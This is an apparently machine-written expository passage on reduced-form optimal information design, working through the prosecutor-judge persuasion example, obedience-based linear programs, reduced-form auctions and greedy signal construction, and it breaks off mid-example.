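# Reduced-form optimal information design: choosing action probabilities first and the signal second

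## Signals, beliefs and the idea of a reduced form

Information design is the part of economic theory that studies how a sender can influence a receiver's decision by controlling what the receiver learns about an uncertain fact. The receiver then chooses an action that matters to both. The sender cannot pay the receiver, restrict the choice of actions or change what each action yields. Bergemann and Morris's (2019) survey of the field, *Information Design*, lists applications to school grades, rating systems, price discrimination and stress tests for banks.

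Designing the sender's information directly can mean choosing thousands of probabilities at once. In the reduced-form method, the designer first chooses a few probabilities that describe how the receiver will act, considering only values that some information could produce. The designer then constructs the information that produces them.

### The prosecutor and the judge

The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A judge must convict or acquit a defendant. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one. The prosecutor gets 1 if the judge convicts and 0 if he acquits, whatever the truth. The state, which is unknown, is whether the defendant is guilty. The judge and the prosecutor share an initial belief, called the prior, that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3.

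The prosecutor controls only the investigation, including which forensic tests to run, whom to subpoena and what to ask an expert witness. Formally, she chooses a signal, a rule giving the probability of each message in each state. The judge knows the rule, sees the message and revises his belief by Bayes' rule. He convicts if this revised belief, called the posterior, gives guilt a probability of 0.5 or more.

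If the investigation is worthless, the judge stays at 0.3 and always acquits. If it settles the matter completely, he convicts every guilty defendant and nobody else, which means a conviction in 30 percent of cases. The prosecutor can do better than either. Suppose the signal has two messages, g and i. A guilty defendant always produces g, and an innocent one produces g with probability q. After g, the posterior probability of guilt is

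0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q),

which is at least 0.5 exactly when q ≤ 3/7. The overall probability of conviction is 0.3 + 0.7q, which grows with q, so the prosecutor sets q = 3/7 and obtains 0.6. Sending g less often in the guilty state would only hurt her, since it would lower the number of convictions and make g weaker evidence. The judge knows that 70 percent of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to secure convictions, and he still convicts 60 percent of them.

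At this optimum the judge is certain of innocence when he acquits and indifferent between the two verdicts when he convicts. The conviction probability of 0.6 therefore depends on Kamenica and Gentzkow's convention that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers. If the judge instead acquitted whenever he was indifferent, the prosecutor could get arbitrarily close to 0.6 but not reach it. For instance, q = 0.42 gives a posterior of about 0.505 and a conviction probability of 0.594.

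The result also depends on commitment. The prosecutor fixes the signal before anyone knows the state, and she must report whatever message comes out. If she could pick the message after learning the truth, she would always send g; the judge would anticipate this, learn nothing from g, and acquit. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the assumption with cases in which law or procedure enforces it. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and major biomedical journals consider only clinical trials registered before anyone enrolled. Where nothing enforces commitment, the model still gives an upper bound on the sender's gain, because no other communication game with the same preferences and prior gives the sender more. Some newer work drops the assumption. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), for example, the sender receives several signals and chooses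 one to reveal.

### Recommendations and the linear program

The model doesn't limit the number of messages, so a signal could have fifty, each leading to a different posterior. The search for an optimal signal becomes manageable because the sender can do just as well using only recommendations, which are messages that each name an action for the receiver to take.

The 2009 working-paper version of Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* has the clearest argument. If we merge all of a signal's messages that lead to the same action, the belief after the merged message is a weighted average of the beliefs after the separate ones. The receiver's expected payoff from an action is linear in his belief, so an action that is best at each of several beliefs is also best at any average of them. Merging therefore leaves the probability of each action in each state unchanged.

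Suppose, for example, that an investigation leaves the judge with a probability of guilt of 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 or 0, and that these beliefs arise with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, so their average equals the prior of 0.3. He convicts at the first two beliefs and acquits at the others. If a single signal, "convict", replaces the first two, he receives it with probability 0.3 and his belief is then 0.18/0.3 = 0.6, so he still convicts. If "acquit" replaces the other two, his belief is 0.12/0.7, or about 0.17, so he still acquits. The verdicts are unchanged whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, because the merged signals omit only detail that did not affect his decision.

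So the sender can restrict attention to recommendations, provided the receiver wants to follow them. This proviso is obedience. Write S for the set of states, A for the set of actions, p(s) for the prior probability of state s, and x(s, a) for the joint probability that the state is s and the sender recommends a. Let v(s, a) and u(s, a) be the payoffs of the sender and the receiver. The sender's problem is then to maximise

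Σₛ Σₐ v(s, a) x(s, a)

subject to three sets of constraints:

- obedience: Σₛ u(s, a) x(s, a) ≥ Σₛ u(s, a′) x(s, a), for every recommended action a and every alternative a′;
- consistency with the prior: Σₐ x(s, a) = p(s), for every state s;
- x(s, a) ≥ 0 throughout.

The posterior after recommendation a is x(s, a) divided by the total probability of that recommendation. This divisor appears on both sides of the comparison between a and a′, so it cancels, and no posterior appears in the obedience condition. The condition is therefore linear in x, and the whole problem is a linear program that standard software can solve.

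In the courtroom there are four unknowns. Obedience to "convict" requires x(guilty, convict) ≥ x(innocent, convict), and obedience to "acquit" requires x(innocent, acquit) ≥ x(guilty, acquit). The solution is:

| | convict | acquit | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| guilty | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| innocent | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| total | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

Dividing each row by its total turns the table back into a signal, and 0.3/0.7 is the 3/7 of the Bayes calculation.

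Vohra, Toikka and Vohra (2023), in *Bayesian persuasion: Reduced form approach*, call this the obedience formulation. It has |A||S| variables, one for each pair of action and state. Ten actions and a thousand states give 10,000 variables, which is easy for a computer to handle but hard to reason about by hand. Other problems are much larger. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, Dughmi and Xu (2015) consider a receiver who picks one of n options, each of which may be of m types. A state specifies the type of every option, so there are mⁿ states and n·mⁿ variables, and the number of variables grows exponentially with the number of options. Ten options with three types each give 590,490 variables.

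Two other formulations are in common use. One treats the signal as a way of splitting the prior into posteriors. A signal can produce any collection of posteriors whose probability-weighted average equals the prior. The prosecutor splits 0.3 into 0 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6. If τ is the probability of a posterior μ, the signal sends the corresponding message in state s with probability μ(s)τ/p(s), which for "convict" and innocence is 0.5 × 0.6/0.7 = 3/7 again. The other formulation is geometric. It plots the sender's expected payoff against the receiver's belief and adds the concave envelope, the lowest concave curve that nowhere falls below the plot. The envelope's height at the prior is the most the sender can get. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, still states the model's main theorem in this form. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 for beliefs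 below 0.5 and 1 from there on. The envelope rises as 2μ, where μ is the probability of guilt, up to μ = 0.5 and is flat afterwards, so its height at 0.3 is 0.6. The drawing is practical only with two or three states.

### Keeping fewer numbers

Bergemann and Morris recommend solving such problems in two steps, first finding every outcome that obedience allows and then choosing the one the designer likes best. The first step does not depend on the designer's preferences, so its answer can be reused when they change. In their example, a firm decides whether to invest. Two states are equally likely, and investing loses 1 in the bad state and gains 0.55 in the good one. A recommendation rule consists of the probabilities of investment in the bad and good states, p_B and p_G. Obedience requires p_G ≥ p_B/0.55. The pairs (p_B, p_G) that satisfy this condition form a triangle with corners at (0,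 0), where the firm learns nothing, (0, 1), where it learns everything, and (0.55, 1), the best point for a government that wants as much investment as possible.

A reduced form simplifies the description of a signal further by keeping only a few action probabilities and averaging out the rest. If the government cares only about how often the firm invests, the single number (p_B + p_G)/2 is enough, and it can take any value from 0 to 0.775.

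The courtroom shows the whole procedure. The prosecutor's payoff depends on the four unknowns only through the conviction frequency

z = x(guilty, convict) + x(innocent, convict).

So let z be the only variable. The judge obeys "convict" only if the second term is no larger than the first, and the first cannot exceed the prior probability of guilt, 0.3, so z ≤ 0.6. Conversely, for any z between 0 and 0.6, we can set both terms equal to z/2. The judge is then indifferent when he hears "convict", and obeys. When he hears "acquit", the remaining probability is 0.3 − z/2 on guilt and 0.7 − z/2 on innocence, so he obeys then too. The feasible set is therefore the interval from 0 to 0.6.

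Given this interval, the four-variable program reduces to maximising z subject to 0 ≤ z ≤ 0.6. The argument above also gives a signal for each such z, which recommends conviction with probability (z/2)/0.3 in the guilty state and (z/2)/0.7 in the innocent state. At the maximum, z = 0.6, these probabilities are 1 and 3/7.

The argument for the interval has to show both that no value outside it is feasible and that every value inside it is. Without the obedience constraint the interval would be longer, because a rule that always recommends conviction has z = 1. This value is realisable, meaning that some recommendation rule produces it, but it is not feasible, because the judge would ignore the recommendation.

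Averaging loses information about how often the verdict is correct. For example, when z = 0.45, one obedient signal has x(guilty, convict) = x(innocent, convict) = 0.225, and the judge reaches the right verdict with probability 0.7, the same as with no information. Another has x(guilty, convict) = 0.3 and x(innocent, convict) = 0.15, and the judge is right with probability 0.85. The prosecutor is indifferent between the two signals, so she needs only z, but a sender who cared at all about correct verdicts would need more.

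The feasible values of x form a solid with flat faces in a space of |A||S| dimensions, and the feasible reduced forms are the projection of that solid onto a space of fewer dimensions. The difficulty is finding inequalities that describe this projection without x, and the method helps only when those inequalities are simple enough to use. The judge example needed only one inequality, so it is a good introduction, but it understates how hard the general case can be.

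### Where the idea comes from

Reduced forms began in auction theory. A seller has one item and several bidders, each of whom privately knows his type, roughly how much he wants the item. A full allocation rule names a winner, possibly at random, for every combination of types. A bidder deciding what to bid needs only his interim winning probability, the chance that he wins given his own type, averaged over the types of the others. Suppose there are two bidders, each equally likely to be keen or lukewarm, and the rule favours the keener bidder and tosses a coin in a tie. A keen bidder then wins with probability 3/4 and a lukewarm one with probability 1/4. These two probabilities are the rule's reduced form. Lang (2023), in *A Belief-Based Characterization of Reduced-Form Auctions*, interprets each as a belief, the posterior probability of winning held by a bidder who knows only his own type.

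Not every pair of numbers is possible, since two keen bidders cannot both win the same item. Eric Maskin and John Riley encountered the question of which pairs are possible in 1984, while studying auctions with risk-averse buyers. Matthews (1984), in *On the Implementability of Reduced Form Auctions*, conjectured which inequalities settle it, and Border (1991), in *Implementation of Reduced Form Auctions*, proved the conjecture. The approach is still used for auctions where the seller's revenue is not linear in the winning probabilities. In that case, as *Reduced Forms* (2026) explains, the seller cannot find the best auction by maximising separately at each point.

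Recommending an option to a receiver resembles awarding an item to a bidder, except that the receiver must also want to follow the recommendation. Dughmi and Xu made this connection between persuasion and auctions in 2015, and described their variables as succinct "reduced forms" for signals. Those variables record how likely each option is to be of each type when the sender makes a given recommendation. *The Core of Bayesian Persuasion* states the link for a designer who cares about actions and not about the state, and who therefore chooses among the distributions of actions that some information can produce.

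Vohra and colleagues, whose paper first circulated in May 2022, built a reduced form of persuasion on those distributions. Their variables are the action frequencies, meaning the overall probability that the receiver takes each action, so there are |A| variables instead of |A||S|. In the smallest case, with two actions, the conviction frequency z determines the other frequency.

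## Choosing which probabilities to optimise over

The conviction frequency was enough in the courtroom example because the prosecutor cares only about the verdict and the judge's obedience constraints reduce to a single inequality, z ≤ 0.6. Either condition can fail in another problem, and the designer then needs different variables.

### A test for the variables

Let x be a full recommendation rule, the table of joint probabilities x(s, a), and let r be a shorter list of numbers computed from x. The designer can optimise over r if it meets two requirements:

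- payoff: the sender's expected payoff is a function of r, so any two rules with the same r pay her the same;
- feasibility: there are conditions on r alone that hold exactly when some obedient rule produces r.

If the sender cares only about the action, the action frequencies are enough to calculate the sender's expected payoff. In their 2022 working paper, Vohra and colleagues call it "less obvious" that the frequencies can also express obedience, because persuasion works by pooling states and the frequencies don't show which states the sender has pooled.

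With finitely many states and actions, a set of conditions on r always exists. The constraints on x are linear, so the designer can add them with non-negative weights chosen to make x cancel, leaving an inequality in r. In the courtroom, adding the obedience inequality for "convict" to twice the inequality x(guilty, convict) ≤ 0.3 gives z ≤ 0.6.

Vohra and colleagues obtain their conditions on action frequencies by the same kind of elimination. Finitely many combinations of constraints are enough, but their number can grow very fast, and a million inequalities in ten variables may be harder to use than the original linear program. So in practice the list of conditions must be short, or at least quick for a computer to check. *Revealed Information* (Doval, Eilat and colleagues, 2025) gives such a list for action frequencies when there are at most three states. With more states, its inequalities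 are still necessary, but in general they don't guarantee that an obedient signal exists.

A given r is feasible if some obedient rule produces it, but other rules that produce the same r may be disobedient. In the courtroom, z = 0.45 is feasible, but a prosecutor could also reach 0.45 by recommending conviction only for innocent defendants, and the judge would ignore her. Dughmi and Xu's variables avoid this problem because they determine the receiver's payoff from following or ignoring each recommendation, so rules with the same values are either all obedient or all disobedient. The designer can therefore use any rule that produces the optimal values, but if she kept only z, she would still have to find an obedient rule among those that produce it.

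### The usual candidates

For a single receiver, the usual choices run from finest to coarsest as follows:

- Action probabilities state by state (|A||S| numbers) are the full recommendation rule, so they always suffice. With two actions they amount to one number per state. *Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions* (2024), where a designer controls what an uncommitted sender learns, shows that this number can be 0 or 1 in all but at most one of the states where sender and receiver disagree.
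- Correct-action probabilities (|S| numbers) require the receiver to have a single best action in each state. With two actions they lose nothing, because he takes the other action the rest of the time. With more actions, the sender's payoff must depend only on the state and on whether he is right, since these numbers do not record which mistake he makes.
- Action frequencies (|A| numbers) meet the payoff requirement when the sender's payoff depends on the action and not on the state. They are also often the only data an outsider has. An analyst may know how often a judge grants bail but not how often the judge grants it to defendants who go on to reoffend, and this is the problem that Doval and colleagues set out to solve.

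Other choices suit problems in which the state, the audience or the receiver's own knowledge has more structure:

- Probabilities by option type apply when the receiver picks one of n options, each of m possible types. They give the joint probability that the sender recommends option i and option j has type k, and they suffice when an option's payoffs depend only on its own type. There are n²m of them, so ten options of three types need 300 numbers instead of 590,490. Recording only the type of the recommended option is enough for an auction but generally not for persuasion, a distinction that Dughmi, Kempe and Qiang (2018), in *Alea Iacta Est*, draw between first-order and second-order interim rules.
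- Probabilities by receiver apply when the sender makes private recommendations to several people. They give each person's probability of acting in each state. They suffice when the sender's payoff is a sum over receivers and no receiver cares what the others do, because they leave out correlation across receivers.
- Probabilities by receiver type apply when one receiver holds private information, and they give the probability that each type of receiver acts. If payoffs are linear in the state, a signal matters only through the distribution of posterior means it generates. *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* uses a closely related variable, each type's expected payoff, which is an integral of that distribution.

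### When equal frequencies pay differently

Action frequencies can fail the payoff requirement as soon as the sender cares about the state in which the receiver acts. Suppose two states are equally likely and the receiver is indifferent between acting and not acting in both of them. The sender gains 1 if he acts in state 1 and nothing otherwise. Since the receiver is always indifferent, he obeys every recommendation rule, and obedience plays no part in what goes wrong. Three of the rules are:

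| The receiver acts | in state 1 | in state 2 | frequency | sender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only in state 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| half the time in each state | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| only in state 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

All three have the same frequency, so the frequency alone doesn't determine the sender's payoff. The designer could instead assign to each frequency z the best payoff that any rule with that frequency achieves, which here is the smaller of z and 1/2. But to find that payoff, she has to return to the state-by-state probabilities and solve a version of the original problem for every z, which is the work the reduced form was supposed to save.

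A better fix is to optimise over p₁, the probability that the receiver acts in state 1. The sender's payoff is then p₁/2, and every value of p₁ between 0 and 1 is feasible. This reduced form also has only one variable, and it meets both requirements.

### Payoffs as variables

A designer who cares about how a signal treats different people can optimise over their expected payoffs. *Information Payoffs* (Doval and Smolin, 2021) does this for a population of several types, such as high- and low-quality sellers, about whom an observer forms a belief. An interim payoff profile lists each type's expected payoff under a given signal, and the paper characterises the set of profiles that some signal can produce. The published version, *Persuasion and Welfare* (2024), calls this set the Bayes welfare set.

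Each payoff in the profile is an average for one type, while Bayes' rule restricts the average of posteriors over the whole population. Doval and Smolin connect the two by reweighting. The probability that type θ receives a message leading to the posterior μ is μ(θ)/μ₀(θ) times the probability for the population as a whole, where μ₀ is the prior. If we multiply type θ's payoff at each posterior by this factor, the average over the whole population's messages equals type θ's expected payoff. A profile is therefore possible exactly when some distribution of posteriors averages to the prior and the vector of all types' reweighted payoffs averages to the profile under the same distribution. We can find all possible profiles by plotting the reweighted payoffs of all types against the posterior, taking the convex hull of the graph, and slicing it at the prior.

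Their example is an online marketplace in which half the sellers are of high quality. A seller's profit is 0 if buyers think the probability of high quality is below 1/3, 1/2 if it is at least 1/3 but below 2/3, and 1 if it is 2/3 or more. The observer's response is already built into these profits, so there is no separate obedience condition. Four possible rating systems give the following profits:

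| Rating system | low-quality seller | high-quality seller | average |
|---|---|---|---|
| no ratings | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| full disclosure | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| good rating for every high-quality seller and half the low-quality ones | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| good rating for 2/3 of high-quality sellers and 1/3 of low-quality ones | 2/3 | 5/6 | 3/4 |

In the last row, buyers put the probability of high quality at 2/3 after a good rating and 1/3 after a bad one, so even a badly rated seller earns 1/2. No rating system can let both types earn 1, because buyers would have to put the probability of high quality at 2/3 or more after every rating, and their beliefs must average 1/2.

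The reweighting also shows that a low-quality seller's expected profit is at most 2/3. His factor is 2(1 − μ), where μ is the probability buyers assign to high quality, so his reweighted profit is 0 when μ is below 1/3 and at most 2/3 otherwise. His expected profit is an average of these reweighted values.

In an ordinary persuasion problem, the last two rows are equally good, since both reach the highest possible average of 3/4. A planner who wants to help the worse-off type would choose the last one. A platform that has to retain both types would also choose it if low-quality sellers could earn 0.6 elsewhere, because they would leave under the third row. We also need interim payoffs when a sender chooses the signal after learning the state, or cannot commit to one, since her incentive to deviate depends on her payoff in each state separately.

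The slice is easy to draw with two types but hard to visualise with many. A profile is efficient if no other profile improves on it for all types. Doval and Smolin show that every efficient profile solves an ordinary persuasion problem in which the planner gives each type some non-negative weight. In the platform's problem, the constraint that a type must be willing to participate raises that type's weight by the constraint's Lagrange multiplier.

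### The procedure in five steps

The method has the same steps whichever variables the designer picks, and mistakes show up differently at each step. The numbers come from the courtroom example, which has a prior of 0.3.

1. Choose the variables, and look for two rules that agree on them but pay the sender differently. Suppose the prosecutor now loses half a point for each wrongful conviction. The two obedient signals compared earlier at z = 0.45, with wrongful-conviction probabilities of 0.225 and 0.15, now pay her 0.3375 and 0.375, so z is no longer enough.

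2. Derive the feasibility conditions. If one is missing, the optimum may come out too high, and the designer discovers this when she cannot construct an obedient signal that reaches it. A condition that is too strict is harder to catch. If she mistakenly thought that the judge needed a posterior of 0.6 to convict, she would conclude that z ≤ 0.5. The resulting signal would be perfectly valid, and it would cost the prosecutor a sixth of her convictions. The best protection is to solve the full linear program for a small case and compare the answers.

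3. Optimise. A frequent source of error is mixing up probabilities given the state with joint probabilities. The optimal signal recommends conviction with probability 1 for the guilty and 3/7 for the innocent. The plain average of these is about 0.71, but weighting them by the prior gives the correct 0.6. Recomputing the sender's payoff from the finished signal exposes the slip. The maximum may also fail to exist, as it does if an indifferent judge acquits, and a solver that ignores this will still report 0.6.

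4. Construct the signal. A probability above 1 means that the conditions were too loose. For instance, z = 0.64 would require a joint probability of at least 0.32 for convicting the guilty, and so a recommendation to convict them with probability 0.32/0.3, or about 1.07. The construction can also reach the right values with a disobedient rule, like the one that recommends conviction only for the innocent. With infinitely many states, the rule must be measurable as well, or its averages are not defined.

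5. Check obedience and consistency with the prior on the full table x(s, a), without using the reduced variables. Both checks are necessary. Suppose a table has 0.35 on convicting the guilty, 0.35 on convicting the innocent and 0.3 on acquitting the innocent. The entries add up to 1, the judge would obey both recommendations, and he would convict 70 percent of the time. But the guilty row adds up to 0.35 when the prior is 0.3, so no signal can produce this table.

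## The probability of the correct action in each state

When the receiver has only two actions, the probabilities of the correct action in each state completely describe a recommendation rule. Obedience is then a single inequality in these probabilities, and a sender who always wants the same action can find her best rule by sorting the states.

### Obedience as one inequality

Let u(s) be what the receiver gains by acting in state s instead of not acting. Acting is correct in the good states, where u(s) is positive, and a mistake in the bad states, where u(s) is negative. If u(s) is zero, the sender can recommend either action in that state without affecting the receiver's incentive to follow recommendations, so we can leave such states out. Let q(s) be the probability that the receiver takes the correct action in state s. The receiver acts with probability q(s) in a good state and 1 − q(s)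 in a bad one.

A mistake in state s costs the receiver |u(s)|, and the state occurs with probability p(s). Write w(s) = p(s)|u(s)| for the stake in state s, G for the sum of the stakes in the good states and B for the sum in the bad ones. A receiver who hears "act" obeys if his expected gains in the good states cover his expected losses in the bad ones. A receiver who hears "don't act" obeys if the losses he avoids cover the gains he gives up:

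- "act": Σ w(s)q(s) over good states ≥ Σ w(s)(1 − q(s)) over bad states;
- "don't act": Σ w(s)q(s) over bad states ≥ Σ w(s)(1 − q(s)) over good states.

If we move every term in q to the left, both conditions have the same left-hand side, the sum of w(s)q(s) over all states. The right-hand side is B for "act" and G for "don't act". The rule is therefore obedient exactly when

Σₛ w(s)q(s) ≥ max(G, B).

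A receiver who never acts is right in every bad state and wrong in every good one, so he scores B. One who always acts scores G. Correct-action probabilities are feasible exactly when the receiver does at least as well as he could with no information. An obedient rule never leaves him worse off than that, since he can always ignore the sender. Conversely, with two actions, he will obey any rule that leaves him no worse off.

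In the courtroom example, the stakes are 0.3 for a guilty defendant and 0.7 for an innocent one, so the condition is 0.3q(guilty) + 0.7q(innocent) ≥ 0.7. Under the prosecutor's best signal, the judge takes the correct action with probability 1 when the defendant is guilty and 4/7 when the defendant is innocent, so the condition holds with equality.

### The greedy rule

Suppose the sender gets 1 whenever the receiver acts, whatever the state. If G ≥ B, the receiver acts without any information, so the sender should tell him nothing. Otherwise she should recommend acting in every good state, which benefits both of them and creates slack of G in the obedience condition for "act". Recommending action in a bad state uses up |u(s)| of this slack for each unit of probability, so she should start with the bad state where the receiver loses least from acting and continue in order of increasing loss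 until the slack runs out.

Take four equally likely states with u = (−9, −5, −1, 5). With no information the receiver expects to lose 2.5 by acting, so he doesn't act. The common prior of 1/4 multiplies every term, so we can leave it out while we count slack:

| State | u | Probability of "act" | Slack left | Correct-action probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
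| 2 | −5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | −9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The receiver acts with probability (1 + 1 + 0.8 + 0)/4 = 0.70. Under full disclosure he would act only in state 4, with probability 0.25. He hears "don't act" only in states 1 and 2, where acting would hurt him, so he follows that recommendation too. His overall expected gain is zero, the same as with no information.

To see that no rule does better, let x₁ to x₄ be the probabilities of acting in the four states. Obedience to "act" requires (5x₄ − x₃ − 5x₂ − 9x₁)/4 ≥ 0. If we add a fifth of this non-negative quantity to the frequency of acting, (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/4, the frequency can be no larger than the result:

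(2x₄ + 0.8x₃ + 0·x₂ − 0.8x₁)/4 ≤ 2.8/4 = 0.70.

The weight of 1/5 is the value of slack, since one extra unit would let the sender raise the probability of recommending action in state 2 by 1/5.

Renault, Solan and Vieille (2014), in *Optimal Dynamic Information Provision*, derive this rule for an adviser who earns a fixed fee whenever an investor invests. They also show that the solution is unique if no two bad states have the same payoff. If states 1 and 2 both had a payoff of −5, the sender could use the last four units of slack in either state. The correct-action probabilities would depend on that choice, but the frequency would stay at 0.70.

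Renault and colleagues mainly study an investor who decides repeatedly while the state changes. The greedy rule, which maximizes the probability of investment in the current round, can fail in this setting. Suppose investing yields 99 in state 1, −1 in state 2 and −99 in state 3. The investor initially assigns probability 0.02 to state 1 and 0.98 to state 3. In each round the state stays the same with probability 1/2 and otherwise moves permanently to state 2. A greedy adviser pools state 1 with an equal probability of state 3, so the investor invests with probability 0.04. Otherwise he learns that the state is 3 and never invests, because state 1 can no longer occur. If the adviser instead says nothing for one round, the belief becomes (0.01, 0.5, 0.49). She can then pool state 1 with all of state 2, where the loss is small, and the investor invests with probability above 0.5. With a discount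 factor of 0.5, the discounted share of rounds with investment is at most 0.04 under the greedy policy and at least 0.126 if she waits. They prove that the greedy rule is always optimal with two states, so it can fail only with three or more.

### A sender who doesn't know the payoffs

Computer scientists call the same procedure the fractional knapsack. The states are items, the receiver's losses are their weights, and the sender may pack a fraction of an item. *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2021) uses it to study a sender who knows which states the receiver likes better but not by how much.

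The states lie along a line from 0 to 1, worst first, each with a length equal to its prior. The greedy rule recommends acting whenever the state falls above a cutoff, which is 0.3 in the four-state example. If the sender sets the cutoff too low, the receiver ignores her recommendation and she gets nothing. If she sets it too high, she loses only the cases between the right cutoff and hers.

Their solution is to draw the cutoff y at random, with density 1/(1 − y) between 0 and 1 − 1/e (about 0.63), and to tell the receiver both the cutoff and whether the state lies above it. Suppose the best cutoff is t, in this range. The sender gets 1 − y when y ≥ t and nothing otherwise. The factor 1 − y cancels the density, so her expected payoff is 1 − 1/e − t. She would get 1 − t if she knew the receiver's payoffs, so not knowing them lowers her payoff by 1/e, about 0.37, wherever t lies in the range.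 In the example she gets 0.33 instead of 0.70. No signal guarantees a smaller shortfall when the best state has a prior of at most 1/e. If she doesn't know even the order of the states, the smallest shortfall she can guarantee approaches 1 as the number of states grows.

### When the sender's gain varies by state

A sender may care more about some states than others, so let g(s) be her gain when the receiver acts in state s. Each unit of slack used in a bad state adds g(s)/|u(s)| to her payoff, so she ranks the bad states by this ratio. *Information Design with Unknown Prior* (Li and Lin, 2024) gives the general solution for a sender who prefers action in every state. She recommends action with certainty in the good states and the top-ranked bad states, with a probability between 0 and 1 in the state where the slack runs out, and never in the bad states ranked below it.

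In the four-state example, let g = (6, 2, 1, 1):

| Bad state | Sender's gain | Receiver's loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 9 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 0.4 |

State 3 uses 1 of the 5 units of slack, and the remaining 4 let the sender recommend action in state 1 with probability 4/9. The correct-action probabilities are then (5/9, 1, 0, 1). The receiver acts with probability 0.61, compared with 0.70 under the earlier rule, but the sender earns 1.17 instead of 0.90.

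She may even recommend an action she dislikes. Suppose she now loses 1 from action in state 4, so g = (6, 2, 1, −1). Only state 4 provides slack, so by recommending action there she loses 1 but can gain 1 in state 3 and 6 × 4/9 = 2.67 in state 1. She keeps the same rule and earns (2.67 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.67, compared with zero if she never recommended action.

The prior affects how far down the ranking the slack reaches but not the ranking itself, because it multiplies both the gain and the loss in each state and cancels. Li and Lin use this to study a sender who does not know the prior and meets a new receiver in each period. She needs to learn only the sum over states of the probabilities of recommending action, which is 2.8 in the first version of the example. If she tries a sum above the optimum, the receiver refuses and she loses the full value of the recommendation, whereas a sum below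 it loses her only a little. By approaching the optimum mostly from below, she can keep her total loss over T periods to the order of log log T, which is small for any realistic T.

The cancellation depends on Bayes' rule. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) considers a receiver who moves only part of the way from the prior to the correct posterior. If he moves halfway, his expected gain after "act" is half the prior average, −2.5, plus half the correct posterior average. He therefore behaves as if his gain in each state were u(s)/2 − 1.25, or (−5.75, −3.75, −1.75, 1.25) across the four states. With g = (6, 2, 1, 1), the ratios for states 1, 2 and 3 become 1.04, 0.53 and 0.57, so state 1 now ranks above state 3. Since the prior average enters every term, the ranking depends on both the prior and the strength of the bias, and a sender who knows neither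 cannot determine it in advance. If the receiver moves less than a third of the way, he would not act even if he learned that the state was 4, so persuasion is impossible.

### A different best action in each state

In a matching problem, each of n states has its own best action, and all the wrong actions in a state are equally bad. For these problems, correct-action probabilities are enough to express feasibility even with more than two actions. Vohra and colleagues give the example of a politician who must choose a policy for an unfamiliar crisis. The right policy for state k raises her chance of re-election by b_k, and any other lowers it by c_k. A think tank designs the studies she reads and cares which policy she chooses.

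Sorting items into categories is also a matching problem, in which the states are the true categories. Huang, Zhao and Zhong (2024), in *Selling Training Data*, show why a designer may need to know the accuracy in each state and not just overall. They compare two safety classifiers on 100 safe and 100 harmful responses. Classifier A wrongly flags 20 safe responses and lets through 40 harmful ones, while B flags 16 and lets through 44, so both are right 70 percent of the time. Training data that corrected 55 percent of the false alarms and all the missed harmful responses would raise A to 95.5 percent and B to 96.4 percent, so the same data is worth more for B.

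Let a_k = b_k + c_k be the difference that matching makes in state k, p_k the prior probability of state k, and x(k, i) the joint probability that the state is k and the sender recommends action i. Action k is correct in state k, so the probability of the correct action in that state is D_k/p_k, where D_k = x(k, k).

Suppose the receiver hears i and considers k instead. The switch changes his payoff only in two states. In state i he gives up the benefit and pays the cost, losing a_i, and in state k he gains a_k. In every other state he is wrong either way. Obedience therefore requires, for every pair of different i and k,

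a_i D_i ≥ a_k x(k, i).

This sets a limit on each kind of mistake. The sender can recommend i in state k with joint probability at most a_i D_i/a_k. She has to place the whole of state k's error probability, p_k − D_k, on the other actions, so it cannot exceed the sum of these limits:

p_k − D_k ≤ Σ a_i D_i/a_k, summing over all i other than k.

If we multiply by a_k and add a_k D_k to both sides, the right-hand side becomes T = Σ a_i D_i, summed over all states, and the condition becomes a_k p_k ≤ T. The sender can satisfy it for each state separately, because the receiver compares state i with one alternative at a time. Recommending action 2 wrongly in state 1 uses up none of the room for recommending it wrongly in state 3. So values of D_k between 0 and p_k are feasible exactly when

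Σ a_k D_k ≥ the largest a_k p_k.

As with two actions, this inequality requires only that the receiver do at least as well as he would with no information. His expected payoff is T minus the sum of c_k p_k. With no information he would choose the action with the largest a_k p_k, and his payoff would be that value minus the same sum.

It also follows that raising any D_k preserves feasibility. *Is Selling Complete Information (Approximately) Optimal?* (2022), which studies a seller of information, uses the corresponding fact about signals, that a recommendation rule stays obedient when the correct-action probabilities rise and the errors fall.

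### Constructing the signal

Given feasible values of D_k, the sender can spread each state's errors over the other actions in proportion to a_i D_i:

x(k, i) = (p_k − D_k) × a_i D_i/(T − a_k D_k), for i different from k.

These entries add up to p_k − D_k, so together with D_k they match the prior. To check obedience, multiply by a_k:

a_k x(k, i) = a_i D_i × (a_k p_k − a_k D_k)/(T − a_k D_k).

Since a_k p_k ≤ T, the fraction is at most 1, so a_k x(k, i) ≤ a_i D_i and the receiver obeys. The formula is undefined only if T = a_k D_k, which means no other action is ever correct. Feasibility then implies D_k = p_k, so state k has no errors to distribute among the other actions. To turn the table into a signal, the sender divides row k by p_k.

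The way she spreads the errors matters even when the correct-action probabilities are feasible. Take three equally likely states, with all a_k equal to 1 and a correct-action probability of 0.4 in each. Then each D_k is 0.4/3, and T = 0.4, which exceeds 1/3. Two rules with these correct-action probabilities are:

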